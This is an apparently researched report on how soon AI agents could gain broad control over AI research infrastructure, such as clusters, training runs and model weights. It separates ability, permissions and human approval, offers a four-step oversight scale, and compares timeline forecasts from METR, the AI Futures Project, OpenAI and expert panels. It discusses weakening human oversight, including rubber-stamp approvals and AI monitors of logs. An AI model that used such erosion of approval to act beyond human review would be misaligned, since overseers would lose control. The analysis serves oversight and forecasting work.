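# How soon AI systems could control the infrastructure of AI research, and how fast they are being given access

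## What it means for AI to control research infrastructure

AI research infrastructure is the software and equipment developers use to make AI systems: the source code, the computing clusters, the pipelines that train and evaluate models, the model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned) and the systems that release finished models to users. For most of the field's history, engineers and researchers operated all of it. The leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now let AI agents operate parts of it. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a code editor or a command line, to carry out many steps of a task with little guidance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

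I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing even better machines. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop on the automation of AI research, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held in July 2025. The participants disagreed about how far and how fast this automation would go, but they agreed that it was worth watching because people would understand and control less of the research and have less time to react to its results.

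Forecasters also disagree about the timing. Some expect agents to be able to run most AI research by about 2028, others in the 2030s or later, and some observers think the choices of developers and governments will matter more than the agents' abilities. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. According to a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, a forecaster who expects powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple the median forecast just by changing the definition of "powerful AI". So it helps to define what there is to control, and what controlling it would involve, before comparing dates.

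### How developers make a frontier model

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, divides the work of making a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It splits these phases into more than sixty tasks, based on a literature review and some brainstorming, and presents the result as a first attempt. OpenAI has since used the six phases to sort what its own agents do. The list covers tasks, and the infrastructure behind them is easier to see by following a single project, such as an attempt to make the next model better at mathematics.

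In the first phase of the project, managers and senior researchers choose what to start, what to continue and how much computing each team gets. They use little infrastructure directly, but they set the quotas that divide a cluster among teams, and these determine which experiments can be run. In the design phase, researchers draw on the records of earlier experiments and the existing code to turn the goal into a testable idea and an engineering specification. For example, they might propose a new kind of practice problem and a small experiment to find out whether it helps.

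Building means changing the shared source code and filling the data stores. For a mathematics project, the team would probably also write training environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practises by trial and error. Reinforcement learning, the training method that uses these environments, strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. One workshop participant, an employee of a frontier company, described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made alone.

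Then the team runs a small version of the experiment and, if that works, a large one. Epoch AI puts three kinds of work in this phase: monitoring training and evaluation runs and fixing problems that arise, keeping the cluster working and well used, and keeping the service through which users reach a finished model stable. This phase involves most of the expensive infrastructure, including the chips, the software that assigns jobs to them, the stored weights, and the isolated "containers" in which a model can execute code during training without affecting anything else. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that a large training run can take three months or more, so a mistake in this phase can waste months of work.

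Researchers then analyze the results by reading the logs, comparing the new model with the old one on an evaluation pipeline, and trying to explain what surprised them. Finally, they communicate findings, feedback, status reports and decisions using ordinary tools, mostly documents and message channels. This phase matters for control because managers rely on those reports to decide on the next project. An agent that writes them has some influence over the decision even if it has no access to the chips.

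Epoch AI cautions that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and that some tasks on its list might disappear. For example, agents that exchange information in another way may not need to write each other memos.

All six phases can involve models that nobody outside the company that developed them has seen. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before any public release. Developers have a strong reason to do this because they can use a better model for the next round of research almost as soon as they have it, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. Internal deployment also means that the public record lags behind what developers are using. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate a substantial part of its research without any outside visibility.

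### Ability, permission and approval

An agent's control over a piece of infrastructure depends on whether it can do the work, whether it has the permissions, and whether a person must approve its actions first. Forecasts often don't distinguish between these conditions, although each can change without the others.

The usual measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.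 The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* illustrates what a 50% horizon means with an agent based on GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

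A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. A company may still not be able to safely hand over every task of two hours or less. METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because a failure is harmful and hard to spot. Deleting old copies of a model's weights to free storage is plausibly one of them. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so the human times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker. METR considers its own values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

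Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, do not always match performance in a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of them led its index of AI capabilities.

An agent's permissions are what its credentials let it read, change, run or spend, and an administrator can alter them in a minute. A company may give wide permissions to a mediocre agent because the work is dull, or deny them to an excellent one because its security team objects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers keep "AI permission lists". For each significant action, such as modifying production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data, the list would state whether an AI system may take it and how much human review it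 needs. The paper warns that the list may not match actual practice if staff grant exceptions freely or approve requests without much thought.

Approval concerns the moment before the action. An agent can hold valid credentials for a cluster while the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, keeps its job waiting until an engineer agrees. How much protection this gives depends on the engineer. Chan and colleagues count someone as having oversight of research only to the extent that the person understands the process and exercises informed control over it. An engineer who clears forty requests before lunch without opening them is approving, but is hardly overseeing anything. (The difference between the oversight that automated research needs and what it gets is the "oversight gap".)

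In this report, broad control means that agents can start, change and stop most of the work on research infrastructure without a person approving each step first. People may still be able to intervene, and a developer could withdraw broad control days after granting it. The agents also need not have aims of their own; perfectly obedient agents could hold broad control.

### A four-step scale

The scale below is this report's own and combines ability, permission and approval. An agent is at a given step for a given kind of work if it can do that work, has the permissions the step requires and is subject to the human check described. The example for every step is launching a training run that would occupy a large part of a shared cluster for a week.

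1. The agent suggests. It reads the results of earlier experiments, writes the configuration file for the run and estimates the cost. It has no credentials for the cluster. An engineer reads the file, perhaps corrects a setting, and submits the job in her own name.
2. The agent acts after approval. It submits the job itself, and the scheduler holds the job until the engineer has agreed. If she is away, nothing starts.
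3. The agent acts, and people review afterwards. The run begins as soon as enough chips are free. The engineer reads the record the next morning and can stop the run if she dislikes it, but the night's computing is gone, and so is the turn of whichever team was next in the queue.
4. The agent acts, and people never review most of its work. It launches, restarts and cancels runs around the clock. People look at a small sample, or at whatever sets off an alarm, and nobody reads the rest.

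Broad control begins at the third step, provided that it covers most of the work. A single company can be on all four steps at once for different tasks. It might let agents start small experiments freely, require a person to sign off on a run of this size, and keep agents away from public releases. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI describes a somewhat similar division. It reports that its researchers use agents heavily, but that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

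An agent can move from the second step to the third without any advance in AI if someone changes a setting in the scheduler or an engineer stops reading the requests. This is the main reason for keeping ability separate from the rest. It is also where the scale differs from Epoch AI's rating of each task on its list, which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). At a rating of 4, the AI system completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. That rating could describe an agent that needs approval before it starts a run, or one that starts the run hours before anyone looks.

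The scale counts only review by people, but a company on the fourth step might have other AI systems read every log, which could catch more than a tired engineer would. Readers who trust such monitors will find the fourth step less alarming. The scale also understates influence. An agent on the first step might have generated the options for a high-stakes decision, drafted the memo and made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff how AI took part in such decisions, including in ways such as these.

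### What forecasters predict instead

None of the prominent forecasts gives a date for broad control, mostly because the data are lacking. Anyone with a set of tasks and access to a model can measure its ability and plot it over time. Permissions are harder to track because they differ between teams, companies hold the records internally, and publishing them could expose security weaknesses. Epoch AI uses the term "streetlighting" for the general hazard of extrapolating what is easy to measure. With no public data series on permissions to extrapolate, forecasters rely on four recurring proxies, all of which mainly measure ability.

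The narrowest is the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines as an AI system that can do all of an AI project's coding and so replace its coding staff. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts its arrival by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to a length that the group guesses would be enough. It adjusts for slower growth in computing and labour, for the help that AI gives to AI research, and for the chance that each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last. METR notes that different values for the last adjustment can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

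Even an exact date for the arrival of an automated coder would not tell us who chooses the experiments or who may launch them. The date could also be too early or too late as an estimate of when AI systems will control research infrastructure. A company might have an automated coder and still require a person to approve every large run, or it might let agents run its cluster overnight while they still need help with difficult code.

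The automated researcher covers more of the six phases. The AI Futures Project's "superhuman AI researcher" adds research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, and it makes all human researchers obsolete. OpenAI's planned automated AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028, is more modest and would work under human supervision. The "research intern" that OpenAI says it already has carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. A system could therefore meet OpenAI's description while only at the second step of the scale, so treating the two researchers as the same milestone makes forecasts seem to agree more than they do. Neither description specifies what the system may do to a cluster without human approval.

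A third approach is to predict the share of research that AI has automated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model that is simple partly because it treats research taste and software engineering as one skill, so it cannot show which skill agents would master first. The remaining 1% also matters for control. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes a case in which AI does nearly everything but progress is still limited by one human activity, such as setting the overall direction. If that activity were approving large runs, research could be 99% automated while people still controlled its most consequential step.

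The Planned Obsolescence post defines full automation by how much the leading AI company depends on its technical staff, rather than by a percentage of tasks. AI research counts as fully automated if the company could fire all of them and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. This is a good test of whether the company needs its researchers, but it doesn't reliably show whether they are in control, because a company that could manage without its engineers may still keep them to guard the cluster.

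The broadest proxy is general AI. Definitions vary, and the AI Futures Project uses a strict one, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group says its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly. Forecasts also depend heavily on the definition. Academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 under one definition of human-level AI and 2116 under another. Either definition requires more than an agent would need to control research infrastructure. An agent that knew no law or biology could still run a cluster competently, so agents could hold broad control well before general AI exists. Agents could also lack that control long after general AI arrives, if developers kept requiring human approval.

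## The case for a handover by about 2028

People who expect AI agents to run most AI research by about 2028 argue that the work is unusually easy to automate and that agents are improving fast enough to take over most of it within two or three years. Their forecasts are mainly about ability, so their case also depends on developers letting capable agents run their clusters. Supporters give a reason to expect this, but they have much less evidence for it than for the rest of their argument.

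### Why developers could automate AI research early

Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work. It happens almost entirely on computers, and much of it has a clear measure of success. An agent that rewrites part of a training program can run the new version and see at once whether it is faster, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. AI companies also have better data on their own workflows, and more expertise in them, than anyone else. Their motive is commercial, since automating its research would give a company a major advantage over its rivals.

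AI systems seem to do much better on work that can be checked quickly. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, estimates that 50% time horizons are about 20 times longer on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to verify than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. The post also estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work. The argument from checkability is therefore strong for the parts of AI research that are easy to check, but much of a company's everyday work evidently isn't.

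Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, that most progress in AI research doesn't require brilliance. Researchers take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, see what breaks, fix that, and enlarge it again. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but most of the work is routine engineering. Clark doesn't think AI systems can invent radical new ideas yet, but he expects they could improve their successors without such ideas, though more slowly.

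Clark's evidence is a set of benchmarks, and he admits that each has flaws. In the hardest part of one test, where agents try to reproduce the results of research papers, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% by December 2025. Anthropic asks its models to make the program that trains a small language model run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, and Clark notes that a person would need four to eight hours to reach four times. Agents do best on tasks like this, where the goal is a single number. They did worse when asked to improve small open models through further training. The best agents scored 25% to 28% as of April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions that human researchers had trained.

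### The main forecasts

OpenAI has a target rather than a forecast. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built the intern-level assistant, by its own measurements, and was making "strong progress" towards an automated researcher by March 2028.

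OpenAI met its first deadline, which is some reason to take the second seriously, although nobody outside the company has confirmed the measurements. It is less clear what OpenAI would have by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, which goes further than the supervised researcher OpenAI describes. OpenAI also admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which then do the same. It says any decision to proceed will depend on whether it can preserve human control.

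Clark thinks there is at least a 60% chance that "no-human-involved AI R&D" happens by the end of 2028. He means an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. He did not expect this to happen in 2026, but thought a demonstration with a smaller model might come within a year or two. He thought frontier models would be harder because they cost far more and depend on the work of many people.

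Chan and colleagues are more cautious. In September 2026 they wrote that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that even full automation within a few years should be taken seriously. They give no probability for either.

These forecasts are less independent than they look, and the agreement between Clark and the paper is closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Clark is one of the paper's authors, as is Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Clark and the paper also both rely on METR's time horizons, so an error in those estimates would affect both.

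### How the AI Futures Project reaches its dates

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts, and it revised them three times in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gives new dates for the automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.)

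Kokotajlo changed both main inputs to the group's extrapolation of time horizons. He cut the 80% horizon required of an automated coder from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland settled on 4.5. With a doubling time of 4 months, the shorter required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

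Nobody knows what horizon is required. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) tried to estimate it for a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone. Lifland's central guess was ten years of human work and Jurkovic's was six weeks, although both were extrapolating the same METR data. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project was calling this a huge weakness of the method and wondering whether any finite horizon would be enough.

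It therefore added a second method, based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The method subtracts one from the uplift to isolate AI's contribution, and assumes that this contribution doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. AI's contribution would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of around May 2028.

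That date depends heavily on the starting value. METR had measured uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which it believed were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to join the study. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the date by a year, to around May 2029. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in April 2026, but Kokotajlo suspects that they overestimate it.

A third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecasters think an automated coder would bring in. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. I would put less weight on this agreement than they do, because the methods share the rest of the model and the same few people chose the inputs.

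The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update was a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had estimated a few days earlier that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

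They checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI systems' research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027. The speed-ups reported by staff pointed to mid-2028. They also reran their main model, kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. Adding an estimate of the speed-up in May made the predicted progress somewhat slower.

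The group's own model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. That is a good reason to change the forecast, but also to be wary of new dates from the same model. The group published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The report that influenced them most is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

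Other people who take short timelines seriously made more cautious forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone acted to slow development. He also quotes Lifland, whose median forecast had moved from about 2030 to 2027 in response to one report and could plausibly move back.

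Anthropic had made an even bolder prediction, that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author thought this unlikely.

### Extending METR's time horizons

Most of these forecasts draw on METR's time-horizon series. Clark summarises the growth in the 50% time horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% horizon at at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon at about 3.1 hours.

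The estimated rate of growth depends on where the trend line starts. Chan and colleagues give a doubling time of about 7 months for the early part of the series and about 3 months since 2024. METR (2026) found 131 days, a little over 4 months, for models since 2023, down from its earlier estimate of 165 days for the same period. The estimate fell when METR switched to a larger set of tasks, which lowered the measured horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose by 55%. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from better measurement of existing models.

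At 16 hours, the series has also reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably, so nobody can measure the next few doublings well until METR has longer tasks. Clark mentions that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, considers horizons of about 100 hours by the end of 2026 a reasonable expectation. That fits a doubling time of 3 to 4 months.

The table below is this report's own calculation from the March 2026 values, assuming a constant doubling time and a 167-hour work month.

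| Horizon in March 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches one month of work | Horizon by mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 3 months | January 2027 | about 4 years of work |
| 16 hours at 50% success | 4 months | May 2027 | about 10 months |
| 16 hours at 50% success | 7 months | March 2028 | about 6 weeks |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 3 months | August 2027 | about 9 months |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 4 months | February 2028 | about 2 months |
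| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 7 months | mid-2029 | about 1 week |

The extrapolation to months-long projects by mid-2028 holds in most of these rows. It clearly fails only if the doubling time returns to 7 months and the work has to succeed 80% of the time. But at 50% success, half of the months-long projects would fail, and each failure could waste a lot of computing. I think the 80% rows are the better guide to what a company would hand over, and even they may be too optimistic.

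The dates would also be later for ordinary company work. Redwood Research estimates that horizons on such work are two or three times shorter, so an agent would need 1 to 1.6 extra doublings. If horizons double every four months, this adds four to six months, and an 80% horizon of one month would arrive in the summer of 2028 instead of February. If they double every seven months, it adds seven to eleven months.

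A month of work is far less than Kokotajlo required of an automated coder. Going from 3.1 hours to a year takes about 9.3 doublings. At a steady 4 months each, they would take until spring 2029. His April median was mid-2028, so he was expecting the doublings to get faster. They might, because AI will help more with AI research or because going from one-month to two-month tasks may be easier than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

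Growth may also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January figures, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) described 80% success on one-month tasks by the start of 2028 as unlikely. The 4-month rate now puts that milestone within weeks of the same date, so the trend has since moved towards the view it argued against. It also expresses doubt that AI companies could get from there to full automation of research in the time available, and the newer data do not address that objection.

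### From task length to authority over a cluster

The weakest step in the case is the inference from what agents can do to what developers let them do. Even if an agent could reliably do a month of work by February 2028, a developer would still have to give it credentials for the cluster and let it start a week-long training run without asking.

The forecasters have treated the difference between benchmarks and real work mostly as a question of skill. Lifland and Jurkovic listed the skills an agent would still need after mastering a benchmark of AI research tasks: handling very large codebases, working from vague goals without tests to check itself against, managing several connected projects, and learning one company's specialised methods. They estimated how many months of progress each would take. For the vague goals, Lifland's central guess was six months, Jurkovic's was three, and the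 average from a group of professional forecasters was eighteen. Their list leaves out the time a company might take to trust the agent with its infrastructure.

Supporters answer that people give AI systems more access as the systems become more capable. Clark writes that people delegate work when they are confident that someone has the skills and will do what they intended without supervision. He thinks engineers and researchers are already handing over larger and more important pieces of work as agents improve. Much of a researcher's day consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, which agents can now do. Some agents also manage teams of other agents, so a person who delegates one project may also be delegating dozens of smaller decisions.

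Competition strengthens the case for an early handover. If agents work around the clock and much faster than people, every approval that waits until morning delays a company while a rival might be moving ahead. Superhuman AI researchers would increase the pressure, because a company that would rather lose its human researchers than its AI researchers has a strong incentive to give the AI researchers whatever access they need.

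I find this convincing for small, reversible jobs, where a mistake wastes an afternoon of computing, but less so for large training runs or access to model weights. Clark's account requires confidence that agents will do what people intended, and time horizons don't measure that. He also sometimes treats a horizon as how long an agent can work independently, although agents often need help. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

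Clark himself gives a reason for companies to hold back. He warns that today's methods for making AI systems behave as intended may break down when AI systems build their own successors, because small errors compound. If a method were 99.9% accurate in each generation, it would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 60% accurate after 500. A developer who took this warning seriously would want to keep requiring human approval for the runs that produce new models, even if agents could do all the work.

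Developers can also get much of the benefit without the handover. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found human researchers at Anthropic still in control of the process and using AI mainly as a research assistant, although METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. If progress can double in speed under those conditions, developers may feel less pressure to remove the remaining approvals than supporters suppose. That pressure could grow if the approvals turn out to limit the next doubling.

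Most of the AI Futures Project's recent dates are also conditional. In August the group clarified that its forecasts assumed development would go as fast as is technically feasible, and in November it assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. These assumptions make sense for forecasting what AI will be able to do, but they leave out some of the decisions that determine who controls a cluster.

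## The case for a slower handover, in the 2030s or later

People who expect a slower handover mostly accept that AI systems are improving quickly, but doubt that this will give them control of research as fast as the trend in time horizons suggests. They argue that tests overstate how useful an agent is at work, that the tasks agents can't do delay the ones they can, and that organisations take years to rebuild their routines around a new tool. They can therefore accept that agents will complete tasks that take a person a month by 2028 and still put the handover in the 2030s.

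### Why high scores may not mean fast research

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). One of their complaints is that benchmarks are a poor measure of economic impact, because they track progress in AI methods rather than the usefulness of products. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people use it to measure.

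In a trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them about 20% faster (METR, 2026). The result is out of date, and METR considers the data from its follow-up experiment unreliable. The trial is still a useful warning that satisfied users and impressive models don't guarantee faster work.

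Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much this might raise a researcher's output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with their remaining tasks, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. Under a standard economic model, output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa also varied how easily code could substitute for other work, and over a wide range the result changed by only about 3%.

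AI progress as a whole would speed up by less, because it also depends on computing power. A formula that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reduces the 2.8 to about 1.8, so eight times as much code would make AI progress about 1.8 times as fast.

These numbers could be too high or too low. Agents may write wordier code than people do, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and Kwa's own central estimate for researchers' output is 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree. But if AI made the non-coding half of the job just 1.3 times faster, the 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

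### Kwa's eight-parameter model

In February 2026, Kwa had already built the problem of the remaining tasks into a forecast, which METR published as a research note. He wrote it in about 15 hours as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. The model is a loop with four steps:

1. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI has automated a share *f* of the research, the same staff can concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much human labour. At 50% automation that is twice as much, and at 99% it is a hundred times as much.
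2. Labour and computing together produce research. Both have diminishing returns, so research output is (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ, where *L* is the number of researchers, *C* is computing, and the exponents α and ζ set how much each one matters.
3. Research makes the software more efficient, which means that developers get more ability out of the same computing. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and a further parameter, β, sets how much harder.
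4. Computing multiplied by software efficiency gives "effective compute". As it grows, the automated share rises along an S-shaped curve that flattens near 100%. The new share goes back into the first step.

Kwa chose a range for each input, based on what he calls educated guesses, and ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. He assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026, and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. In the model, computing grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, while the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Kwa also had to guess how steeply automation rises with effective compute. He assumed that effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%.

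Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that delay the result. First, the AI Futures Model allows time horizons to double ever faster, but Kwa gives software efficiency no boost from this. Second, AI never automates all of the work, however capable it becomes. Third, one task can't substitute for another, so extra output on an automated task never makes up for a shortage on a manual one. He also made one choice that brings the result forward, which was to let computing substitute for labour slightly more easily than the AI Futures Model does.

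The table below uses the middle of Kwa's ranges and holds growth at its January 2026 rate, about 13-fold a year for effective compute. It simplifies the model and is not one of Kwa's own results.

| Share of AI research automated | Human labour per remaining task | Effective compute, relative to the 50% level | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1 | mid-2026 |
| 73% | 4 times | 17 times | September 2027 |
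| 90% | 10 times | 500 times | early 2029 |
| 99% | 100 times | 500,000 times | September 2031 |

Going from 90% to 99% automation takes longer than going from 50% to 90%. In Kwa's full simulations, where the growth rates change, the median date for exceeding 99% automation is late 2032, though his list of findings gives mid-2032. Even then, freeing up people helps only modestly. With his exponents, a hundredfold increase in labour per task multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5, and most of the growth comes from computing.

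This date is about five years later than the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and well over a decade earlier than the dates expert panels give for general AI. Kwa doesn't think it could easily be much later. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his own model, a later date requires both a very flat automation curve and steeply diminishing returns to software research.

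One reader of *A simpler AI timelines model*, the copy Kwa posted on the forum LessWrong, called the model "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa replied that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's forecast. Another reader expected stronger bottlenecks between tasks to have a large effect, but found that adding them delayed the result by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve mattered more, and nobody has measured it. Kwa doubts that anyone could test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

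The table's 90% row may matter most for the question of control, because broad control doesn't require the last few per cent. The model's assumptions are conservative and its headline date is 2032, but it implies that agents could run most of a developer's research around 2029 if the developer were willing. It is therefore weaker support for a handover in the 2030s than the headline date suggests.

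### What expert panels predict

The later dates come mainly from surveys. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. They asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023, a threefold acceleration. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

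The wording is stricter than it looks, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the end of 2026. A tripling that started in 2028 wouldn't count. When the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI systems had outdone human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. The experts may have expected such systems anyway, or thought that something else would hold progress back. METR treats the results as merely suggestive, because there were so few participants and they disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. The forecasts are also about the speed of progress rather than control of infrastructure, so a developer could hand its entire cluster to agents and still see its progress double instead of triple.

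The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is much larger. The institute says it has over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

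The best-known numbers in the case for a slower handover come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. Its survey, run between 20 April and 11 May, asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. To qualify, a system would have to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It would also have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

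The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of general AI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because these years assume that general AI arrives this century, the experts' overall estimate of the chance by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

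Almost every part of that definition puts the date later than when agents could control research. A developer can use a model internally before selling it, and might pay ten times an engineer's wage for an agent that finishes overnight. It also doesn't need to wait for a panel of economists and computer scientists to agree on what to call the system. The same panel gave far earlier dates for a narrower ability, succeeding at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Those dates are a better guide to when agents could run research.

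### The argument from diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more directly about what companies do with capable systems. They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, and a code editor built around it is an innovation. Diffusion is the slower process in which people adopt the editor and change how they work. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy but remained a "normal" technology in their sense. Most factory owners gained little from electric motors until decades after they could buy them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them.

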